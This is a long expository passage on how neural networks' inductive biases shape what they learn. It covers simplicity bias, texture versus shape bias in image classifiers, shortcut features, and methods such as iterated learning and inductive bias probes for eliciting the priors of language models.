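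The added test makes it less likely that the effect is limited to tiny problems. But it cannot repeat the central measurement, because a function of 128 inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ outputs, too many to list. For any realistic network, researchers have to estimate complexity from a sample of inputs, and the result may depend on the sample.

Another referee asked for a statistical test of the match between the predicted and actual results, which the researchers eventually added. A third thought that the theory of infinitely wide networks already explained much of the puzzle. The researchers answered that the theory can predict how well a network will do on a given target, but does not explain why real targets suit networks. Both referees supported publication.

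Sterkenburg has a more philosophical objection. Mingard and colleagues describe Lempel-Ziv complexity as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and suggest exploring links with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this is useful or even meaningful, because any measure researchers can calculate is only one of many computable stand-ins.

A Lempel-Ziv compressor cannot compress the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, so the finding does not depend on one compressor. But those measures were also computable and may miss the same kinds of pattern. It is safer to conclude that these networks favor functions with highly repetitive outputs. This may be more useful to an auditor than a link to a universal prior, because the auditor can ask whether the correct answers for a given task are repetitive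 in that way.

### The volume hypothesis

If simple functions occupy most of the space of weights, the training method may matter less than the architecture. The volume hypothesis is a related claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data take up much more space than those that do badly. If so, SGD would find good solutions mainly because they fill most of that space.

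*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that tests of the volume hypothesis have disagreed. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network fit all its training examples, using at most 32 examples. These networks did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much larger training sets and a method from molecular physics, and found that in many models typical solutions did about as well as those from carefully tuned SGD, or better.

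Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between with 30, 300 and 600 training images. Their networks sorted pictures of digits or clothing into ten classes, and every weight was either +1 or −1. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, so random guessing would have taken far too long to find weights that fit 600 images.

They used the Wang-Landau algorithm instead. A program repeatedly flips a few weights and records the network's accuracy on the training and test images. Each time it reaches a pair of accuracies, it lowers the chance of returning to that pair, which pushes it towards rarer ones. Eventually it visits all the pairs about equally often. How much it has to lower the chance of each pair shows how many settings of the weights produce that pair. The longest search took 645 hours.

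The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest network on digits. Every solution in the random column fits the training images perfectly.

| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of ordinary gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. It generally fell in the other comparisons too, but it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images for a deeper network on digits. With 600 images, gradient descent and SGD were still at least 5 points ahead of random sampling in every case.

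These results suggest that architecture and training both matter, and that training matters more when data is scarce. This is a problem for auditors, because the prior matters most when data is scarce, and that is when sampling random weights predicted the trained network least accurately. Pakman and colleagues allowed only two values for each weight, so networks with ordinary weights may behave differently.

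The volume hypothesis also has a conceptual problem. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new data, so the volume of good solutions depends on more than the network. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat it as a consequence of simplicity bias, which researchers can define without choosing a test set.

### Whether the initial bias survives training

The starting weights have little practical importance if training erases their influence. Das and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that they kept traces of the size of their starting weights under some training procedures but not others. They conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from the training procedure, not the random network.

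A model's initial weights can affect its final weights, even when it learns to fit the data perfectly. Suppose a model with two weights predicts a × b × x and the correct answer is x, so any a and b with a product of 1 fit perfectly. If gradient descent takes very small steps, it keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, it ends with both weights at 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it ends at about 2.06 and 0.49. More training would not bring these two solutions closer together, because both already fit perfectly.

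Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the difference over time. What counts is its accumulated strength:

T = λ × (η₁ + η₂ + … )

Here λ is the strength of the decay and η₁, η₂, … are the learning rates at each step. With batches of 128 pictures, the accuracy gap between the best and worst starting sizes was 17.4 points when the total was about 0.94, and less than one point when it was about 4.7. A reviewer could calculate this total from a training log. Das and colleagues present it only as a rough guide, because they derived it from simple models and tested it on one set of pictures and one family of networks.

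This finding matters for the seven-input experiment, in which the two networks differed only in the size of their starting weights. Mingard and colleagues recorded each result as soon as the network made no training errors, so weight decay could not make the two networks more alike afterwards. Longer training with strong weight decay might have reduced the difference. But Das and colleagues show only that training can erase the effect of the starting size. The architecture stayed the same in each comparison, so its influence could have survived in all the networks.

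### Estimating implicit regularization

Regularization discourages some solutions during training, usually by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. Implicit regularization has the same effect without an added penalty. For example, stopping training early tends to keep the weights small, as a penalty on large weights would.

In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to recover the implicit penalty. They treat a trained network's weights as if they minimized the ordinary loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the slopes of the loss and the penalty must cancel.

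Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and a loss of ½(θ − 3)². Without regularization, θ should end at 3, but it stops at 2, where the slope of the loss is −1. If the unknown penalty has the form ½λθ², its slope at 2 is 2λ, which cancels the slope of the loss when λ = 0.5. Stopping at 2 is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty of that strength. A real network provides one such equation for each weight.

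The method recovered penalties that the researchers had put into deep networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also worked for early stopping in a regression with ten weights. When the researchers replaced early stopping with the estimated penalty, training led to the same weights.

The approach was much less successful with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. The researchers tried to represent dropout as a penalty on the squared weights, but this accounted for only a small part of the remaining slope of the loss. Networks retrained with the estimated penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance.

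Unlike sampling random weights, this approach gives a reviewer a formula that describes the effect of training. The reviewer can check how well the formula fits and whether retraining with it reproduces the model. But someone has to propose the form of the penalty first. Rudoler and colleagues also note that the method suits only features of training that developers can remove and replace, and a good fit does not guarantee that retraining will succeed.

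### Weight norm and program length

Weight decay favors networks with a small norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that for one class of networks, the smallest norm that can compute a function depends on the length of the shortest program for it. These networks apply the same layers repeatedly and can extend their memory, so they can run any program. Their weights are multiples of a fixed step, δ. For functions with very long shortest programs, the theorem states that

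(smallest ‖θ‖ᵖ) / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity and ‖θ‖ᵖ is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to the power p. With p = 2, this sum is the sum of squares that weight decay usually reduces. If every weight is either zero or of size δ, the left side is the number of non-zero weights.

The proof works in both directions. A network with few non-zero weights has a short description, because one can list the positions of those weights, and each of N positions takes about log₂ N bits. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the positions of the non-zero weights and build a small circuit to read and run it. By this formula, a program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights, although the approximation becomes exact only as programs grow without limit.

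The theorem may explain why weight decay improves predictions on new data, but it concerns the smallest possible weights and does not show that training finds them. Musat also derives a limit on the error rate of a network that fits its training data. This limit depends on the size of the weights, not their number. For a network with 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size, the leading term is about 780,000 divided by the number of training examples, so the limit is uninformative for datasets with fewer than about 780,000 examples.

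The theorem does not show that a bell curve on the weights gives Solomonoff's prior either. Musat considers increasingly large networks of this kind with independent random weights. Depending on the average number of non-zero weights, either almost none of the networks has a small norm or almost none produces any output. This result is only partial, but it means we can't yet infer how likely random networks are to compute a function from the size of the smallest network that computes it.

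### What an auditor can learn from the bias

For the seven-input network, the sampling experiment comes close to a written statement of the prior. Anyone can run the published code and list the most common functions with their estimated probabilities. But most functions are far too rare to appear even in 100 million draws, so the experiment can't measure their probabilities. For a large network, a reviewer would have only a summary, such as the distribution over complexity, and that summary would describe the network before training. An estimated penalty describes the trained network better, if it passes the retraining test.

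Such a summary is of little use for predicting how a particular system will behave. Suppose that the first and last of the seven inputs are equal in every training example, and that the correct output always equals both. "Copy the first input" and "copy the last input" then fit the data equally well, and they are equally simple, since each needs three pieces under the Lempel-Ziv measure. A network that treats its inputs alike before training gives both rules the same prior probability. A reviewer could predict that training will find a simple rule, but not which of these two, and they give opposite answers whenever the first and last inputs differ.

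The bias suits the intended use only if the correct function is simple by the same measure. Developers can get some evidence of this by training networks with stronger and weaker biases and comparing their errors on held-out data. In this example, however, both rules would score perfectly on held-out data from the same source. To choose between them, someone has to know that the two inputs can differ after deployment and collect cases in which they do.

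## Image classifiers that learn the wrong feature

Several rules can also fit a set of training photographs equally well. A classifier can recognize a cat by its outline, its fur or the sofa behind it, and each of these may work on ordinary test pictures. In 2018 a behavioral experiment suggested that common image classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. Many researchers had thought that classifiers relied mainly on shape, and accuracy on ordinary pictures had not shown otherwise.

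### The cue-conflict experiment

The classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. According to the usual explanation, their early layers detected edges, and later layers combined these into parts and then whole objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images whose shape and texture came from different objects. They made these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. In one image, a cat has the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

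The researchers made 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as bears, bottles and cars. They showed them to people for 0.3 seconds each, with neutral instructions, and gave the same images to four networks. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

which leaves out answers that match neither cue.

| Viewer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
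| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

All four networks had correctly classified every object and texture picture that went into the mixtures. AlexNet dates from 2012, so researchers had used such networks for about six years before anyone measured this difference from human vision.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data were partly responsible. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs that can almost be classified from local detail alone. A network that used only patches 9 pixels wide had the right category among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet pictures.

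They therefore repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network reached only 10% accuracy on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture could learn to rely on either texture or shape. It was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised this accuracy to 76.7%.

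### Was the bias really towards texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out several problems with the experiment. Style transfer copies color and pieces of outline along with texture. It also spreads the texture across the background, so texture takes up more of the picture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

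Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away fine texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the squares, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. With a coarser 3-by-3 grid, the network kept 83%. They conclude that it relied mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. The method is imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates false edges. But a network that used only fine texture should have kept much more of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled.

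*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original images were hard to recognize. When networks could answer with any ImageNet category, their first choice matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of answers matched neither. The shape bias score leaves out those answers, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%.

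The score can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits, which made the networks less accurate. The original test measured a growing preference for shape, but their new test, which shows shape and texture in separate images, showed that the networks were becoming less sensitive to both.

On the new test, ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, or almost none, compared with 0.77 on the old one. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the new test measures how well a network uses each cue alone, and the old one measures which cue it follows when they conflict. The categories also differ, since Kim and colleagues chose ones with a distinctive shape or texture.

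The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Ordinary convolutional networks recognized objects differently from people, but "texture bias" may be the wrong name for the difference. This matters to a reviewer who wants to predict failures, because a classifier that relies on texture should struggle when an object has an unusual surface, while one that relies on local shape should struggle when something hides the object's distinctive parts.

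### Shape bias in later models

In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested newer models that answer questions about pictures, including early versions of GPT-4 and Gemini with vision. On the original images, most chose the shape between about 53% and 74% of the time. Rewording the prompt moved one model's shape bias from 49% to 72%, so a bias measured in such a model with one prompt may not apply to another.

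Lu, Thorat and colleagues report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) that ordinary networks still typically had a shape bias between 20% and 40%. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, faint and nearly colorless and gradually became clear, imitating how human vision develops from birth to age 25. Its shape bias rose from 34% to 90%. A milder version reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than a normally trained network. Low contrast had a much larger effect than blur, which had been the focus of earlier work.

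Another test uses natural scenes whose layout forms a hidden shape. The specially trained network identified 36% of the shapes, GPT-4o 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%. A network trained on repainted pictures identified only 14%, despite its high score on the cue-conflict test. Training can therefore improve a network's score on one test of shape without giving it a general ability to use shape.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the training objective affects whether a model relies on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* found that standard vision networks still relied mostly on texture, and that guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* reports that models trained to generate images rely more on shape than conventional classifiers do. The large commercial models in these comparisons are older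 than the leading systems of late 2026, which may behave differently.

### How simplicity bias can produce shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. Simplicity bias can lead a network to learn a shortcut even when a better feature is available. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by joining pairs of pictures. Every image in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and every image in the other combined a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

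The trained networks used only the digits. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that replacing the vehicle with another picture did not change their answers. Larger networks, groups of networks, and networks trained to resist deliberate distortions also ignored the vehicles. They had enough capacity and data to learn the vehicles perfectly, so the cause was a preference for the simpler feature. The paper also describes a way to find networks that do use the vehicles.

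In this experiment, the ignored feature was as predictive as the simple one, but it could be far more reliable in use, for instance if new data paired the digits and vehicles differently. Paren (2026) notes in *Sometimes less is more* that Shah and colleagues also found that simplicity bias can harm generalization when the simple feature is less predictive than the other.

The effect occurs with real photographs as well as artificial pairs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found that small networks trained on real photographs depended on only a few combinations of the available inputs.

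This may explain the cue-conflict results, since a network can detect a patch of fur without relating distant parts of the image. But researchers have no agreed measure of how simple a visual feature is, and the training data also matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images, it relied mostly on shape for everyday photographs, more on color for medical images, and more on texture for aerial and satellite images.

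### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature a network will learn. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

total bits = L + N × c

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label once the rule has made its prediction. A perfect rule has c = 0.

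Suppose a classifier must tell low digits from high ones, and the digits are colored. Color indicates the right answer in 75% of examples, so correcting the color rule's errors takes about 0.81 bits per label. The digit's shape always indicates the right answer. If the color rule takes 20 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,020, the color rule gives the shorter total description of the labels up to about 2,500 examples, and the shape rule does after that. If color were right 90% of the time, the switch would come at about 4,300 examples, so a more reliable shortcut takes more data to overcome.

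The same formula also explains the digits and vehicles case. Both rules predict perfectly, so c is zero for each and the formula favors the simpler rule at every value of N. Collecting more examples of the same kind would never change that to the vehicle rule.

More data can even make a network less reliable. In a second experiment by Marty and colleagues, the digit's shape predicted the correct label only 85% of the time. Color predicted the label perfectly within each of two groups of images, but its meaning was reversed between the groups. A pattern in the last column of pixels identified the group, but a network had to memorize 100 such patterns to use this information. Networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when trained on more, even though the patterns would be useless on images from a new source.

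The researchers varied the strength of each feature and the number of patterns, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switching points and those of real networks. This is strong evidence for the theory in a very simple setting, with small networks and images 32 pixels wide. The real networks also switched gradually, using both features for a while.

Marty and colleagues estimated L for a feature by training networks on data in which only that feature was informative and measuring how quickly the networks learned it. A reviewer could do the same for a shortcut, but would first have to suspect it and find a way to isolate it.

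The switching point also depends on the architecture. Paren trained networks on strings in which the label depended on whether a hidden set of bits contained an odd number of ones. Transformers handled unreliable features better than multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks, but had trouble learning complex features even from a lot of data. The multilayer perceptrons kept improving as the data grew. The comparison is not exact, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

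### Equal scores, different features

A network that learned only the digits in Shah and colleagues' pictures would do as well on a standard test as one that learned only the vehicles. The same is true of the two copying rules for the seven-input network. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data and the standard test don't determine which of several predictors a developer will get. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers that scored alike on ordinary pictures but varied more on pixelated ones, which shows that even a change of random seed can matter.

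*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences among models with similar accuracy. The researchers generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scored only if it named both correctly, so local detail could not be enough, and guessing would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

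A transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 23.6% on the paired images. Another of the same design, trained on pictures with captions, scored 75.0% and 77.8%. A reviewer who knew how each was trained might have expected some difference, but the ImageNet scores slightly favored the model that did worse on the paired images.

Doshi and colleagues also found that training on repainted pictures raised the cue-conflict score but had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues got a similar result with hidden shapes, so it is less likely that either result is due to the particular images used.

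### A symmetry built into the architecture

Designers can put some biases into a network openly, and a reviewer can then work out part of its behavior without testing it. Rocha and colleagues built networks to learn a quantity that depends only on distance from a center, falling with the square of that distance. Each network first calculates the distance, r, from a point's coordinates and passes nothing else to its trained part:

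f(x, y) = h(r), where r = √(x² + y²)

The points (3, 4) and (5, 0) are both at distance 5 from the origin, so the network must give them the same output, whatever it has learned. This holds for every rotation, including angles that never appear in the training data.

Consistent with the design, the average error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unseen angles. At unseen distances it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks without the symmetry. The formula does not guarantee accuracy at new distances, because the network has to learn h from data.

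Comparing several networks did not reliably reveal the problem. At unseen distances, the disagreement among the ordinary networks was only 9% of their actual error, because they all continued their predictions in roughly the same direction.

This was a small numerical task, and few properties of photographs are as easy to write down as distance from a point. But image classifiers can have declared limits too. A network that processes only small patches of an image cannot use the arrangement of a whole object. One such network scored no better than chance on Doshi and colleagues' paired images, which a reviewer could have predicted from its design.

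A declared symmetry can be wrong for the task. For example, a classifier that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. Reviewers also have to check the complete system, because one component may not preserve another's symmetry. Convolutional filters treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears, but Rocha and colleagues cite evidence that whole convolutional networks can fail after modest shifts or other spatial changes in the image.

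### What behavioral tests can find

A behavioral test needs no access to a network's weights, so outsiders can use it on commercial models, as Gavrikov and colleagues did. If changing a picture's texture reverses the answer, texture affected that answer. This is weaker evidence that the network normally depends on texture, because when two cues conflict, the network may follow the one that is more conspicuous in the test image. Tests that remove a cue are better for judging what the network normally depends on, and reviewers can be more confident when both kinds of test agree.

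Someone also has to choose which cues to compare. The 2018 experiment compared shape with texture because researchers already had competing theories about them. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed models the names of colors printed in ink of a different color, and the models overwhelmingly followed the word. The 2018 images could not have revealed this bias. In more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, one model sometimes followed the word and sometimes the color, depending on which stood out.

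Testing every possible conflict between cues soon becomes impractical. Ten cues make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and varying the strength of the cues or the wording of the question adds more tests. The list would still omit any cue nobody had thought of, such as the column of pixels in Marty and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can search for unknown shortcuts by training a second network to use features the first one ignored. Morwani and colleagues did this to make a combined system more resistant to noise. A reviewer could use the same method to find pictures the two networks disagree on, then ask an expert what distinguishes those pictures. This would miss shortcuts that both networks share, and it might turn up features that are merely unhelpful.

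Expert judgment is also needed after a test finds a bias. Burgert and colleagues found that removing color sharply reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets they tried. For a skin lesion classifier, relying on color could be a fault if the color comes from a clinic's lighting, or sound medical practice if it comes from the lesion.

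## What pretraining leads a language model to assume

A reviewer of an image classifier can list some likely cues, such as shape, texture and color, and test them against one another. A language model may be given almost any kind of text, so a list of its possible assumptions has no obvious end. Most of those assumptions come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Griffiths and colleagues note that large language models learn from trillions of tokens, whereas people learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words. When researchers train such models on human-sized amounts of text, the results are much less impressive. The untrained network therefore seems to contribute fairly weak assumptions about language, and the model has to learn the rest from the corpus.

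### Pretraining as a prior

Developers adapt a pretrained model in two main ways. Prompting puts instructions or examples into the text the model reads and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training on a smaller dataset. Either way, a little new information can change the model's behavior on a wide range of inputs, and pretraining strongly influences how the behavior changes.

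A prompt changes what a language model expects roughly as evidence updates a Bayesian prior. Suppose a fifth of the documents in a corpus are stories and the rest are news reports. A sentence in which a computer threatens its owner appears in 1 in 100 stories and 1 in 10,000 reports. By Bayes' theorem, a document containing that sentence is a story with probability 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.00008), or about 96%. A model that had learned these frequencies would continue the sentence as a story, although most of its corpus was news.

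Pretraining pushes a model towards such answers for the same reason that TabPFN's training does, but the web, unlike the tables TabPFN's designers generate, does not come from a program that someone wrote.

The comparison with Bayesian updating is looser for fine-tuning. A prior and a dataset determine exactly one posterior, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the examples. A Bayesian learner reaches the same posterior whether it sees independent medical cases before or after legal ones, while a network may partly forget whichever came first. Enough fine-tuning can also produce behavior that the pretrained model would practically never have shown, whereas a Bayesian prior of zero stays at zero. Reviewers also have to infer a language model's prior from its behavior, because the model contains no list of hypotheses and their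 probabilities.

### A chain of guesses

One method for measuring a model's priors comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. In *iterated learning*, each learner sees data from the previous learner, guesses what produced them, and generates new data for the next. If all the learners are Bayesians with the same prior, their guesses eventually follow that prior, whatever data the first learner saw. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applies this method to GPT-4 by prompting it repeatedly.

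To find GPT-4's assumptions about how long men live, researchers told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted age at death, presented it as another man's current age, and asked again.

A case with two hypotheses shows why such a chain settles on the prior. Suppose a machine part comes from factory A or factory B, and the learner's prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A test names the right factory 70% of the time. If the result is "A", the posterior probability of A is

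0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62 = 90.3%

If the result is "B", the probability of factory A is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63.2%. In each round, a program simulates a test result for the factory the learner last guessed. The learner sees only this result and draws a new guess from the posterior. After a guess of A, the chance of guessing A again is 0.7 × 90.3% + 0.3 × 63.2%, or 82.2%. After a guess of B, the chance of guessing A next is 0.3 × 90.3% + 0.7 × 63.2%, or 71.3%.

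| Round | Chance of guessing A, starting from A | Chance of guessing A, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

Both chains approach 80%, which is the prior, and then stay there, because 0.8 × 82.2% + 0.2 × 71.3% is again 80%.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. The distributions they recovered for quantities such as lifespans, film takings and cake baking times broadly resembled those psychologists had obtained from people. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they apply modern life expectancies to ancient Egypt, but GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

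The researchers also tested whether a recovered prior could predict other answers. They asked GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein affects a gene in new sets of results, and compared its judgments with those of Bayesian models that used different priors. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation with GPT-4's judgments was 0.86 using the recovered prior and 0.85 using a uniform prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior was therefore informative, but it added only a little to a uniform prior, which doesn't require running a chain.

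Auditors can also use chains for questions that a model may decline to answer directly. GPT-4's median year was 2042 for the arrival of superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. The outcomes aren't known yet, so these dates describe the model's assumptions but provide little evidence about whether those assumptions are good.

### When the chain gives a false prior

The method works only if the model draws its guesses from a posterior. A learner that always chose the more probable factory would answer A after either test result, so its chain would be 100% A. A learner that repeated the test result would end at 50% A. Neither chain would recover the prior of 0.8.

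The researcher's simulation also has to match what the model assumes about the data. Suppose the model assumes the test is right 90% of the time, but the simulated test is right only 70% of the time. The chain then settles at about 69% for A instead of 80%. In the lifespan experiment, the corresponding assumption is that one is equally likely to meet a man at any age up to his death.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, argue that the sampling problem can arise in practice. Zhu and Griffiths had told GPT-4 how many of 10 coin tosses came up heads, asked it to predict 100 more, and used each prediction to simulate the next 10 tosses. The resulting chains drifted towards all heads or all tails, which would mean that GPT-4 had a prior that most coins are extremely biased. Cui and Yu point out that a model without that prior could produce the same result by copying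 the observed proportion. If 3 of 10 tosses are heads, it predicts 30 of 100, and the next simulated set of 10 might contain 2 heads or 4. The number changes at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. A chain that starts from 3 heads has a 30% chance of ending at all heads and a 70% chance of ending at all tails.

Cui and Yu therefore recommend running the chains from several starting points. A copying model that starts from 7 heads would end at all heads 70% of the time, whereas a Bayesian sampler's results would not depend on the start. They tried this on six models from 2024. GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like a copier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled on distributions centered on fair coins from every starting point. GPT-4o always ended near all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at all tails. All six models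 gave consistent results on lifespans. They did not test the original GPT-4, so copying is only a possible explanation of the earlier coin result.

A chain that fails this check should not count as evidence about a prior. Passing is less conclusive than failing, because the two non-Bayesian learners in the factory example would also reach the same result from every starting point.

A simpler approach is to ask the model to state its prior, as Zou and Liu did for regression. But the model might not use that prior when it makes predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check. The researcher asks the model to predict outcomes for many inputs, finds the regression coefficients that best reproduce those predictions, and compares them with the coefficients the model stated. This works only if the predictions roughly follow the kind of formula the researcher has assumed.

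### Inductive bias probes

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of test, called an inductive bias probe, which examines what a model learns from a small amount of fine-tuning. The tester proposes a world model, which is a claim about the underlying state that the data depend on. For the board game Othello, that state might be the position of the pieces. The tester then invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each, and looks at that copy's predictions for new inputs.

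When the set of possible states is finite, the probe checks whether the model makes the same prediction for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and usually makes different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards. The second check is needed because a model that gave the same answer to everything would pass the first.

Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

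The researchers then made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a simple function of Newton's quantities (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). After fine-tuning, the model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The model also did badly when fine-tuned to predict gravitational force. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not involve distance. The program found the correct law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities,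 so the task was feasible.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with 450 positions and the force at 10 of them. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their pretraining data. More recent models may do better.

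The results for Othello suggest that such models instead learn which next moves are legal. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models had been pretrained only to predict the next move, which did little to teach them to distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

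Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better probe scores did better on new Othello tasks. Their published figures do not support this. They give the correlation between a summary score and performance without its sign, and recalculating it from their tables gives a negative correlation with accuracy on all three tasks, between about −0.5 and −0.96, though one untrained network with an extreme score strongly influences the result. The pretrained transformer scored no better on the probe than an untrained one, yet it correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. A reviewer can use the probe to test a specific claim about what a model has learned, but shouldn't treat the score as a general forecast of how well the model will adapt.

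### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on planets to a few design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The model began with no information about which intervals were neighbors and never fully learned it, so it could not reliably work out distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

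They then varied how many past positions the model could see, and used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating physical quantities from the network's internal signals. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

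One setting therefore determined whether the network represented its data in Kepler's way or Newton's, although the same laws of motion had generated all the data. The Kepler version, which had the longer memory, also predicted better, so a developer who compared only prediction errors would have chosen it.

The two groups measured different things. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network would rely on a quantity in a new task. A linear probe can show that the quantity is present in the network's signals, but not that the network will rely on it. Liu and colleagues did not report an inductive bias probe on their Newtonian version.

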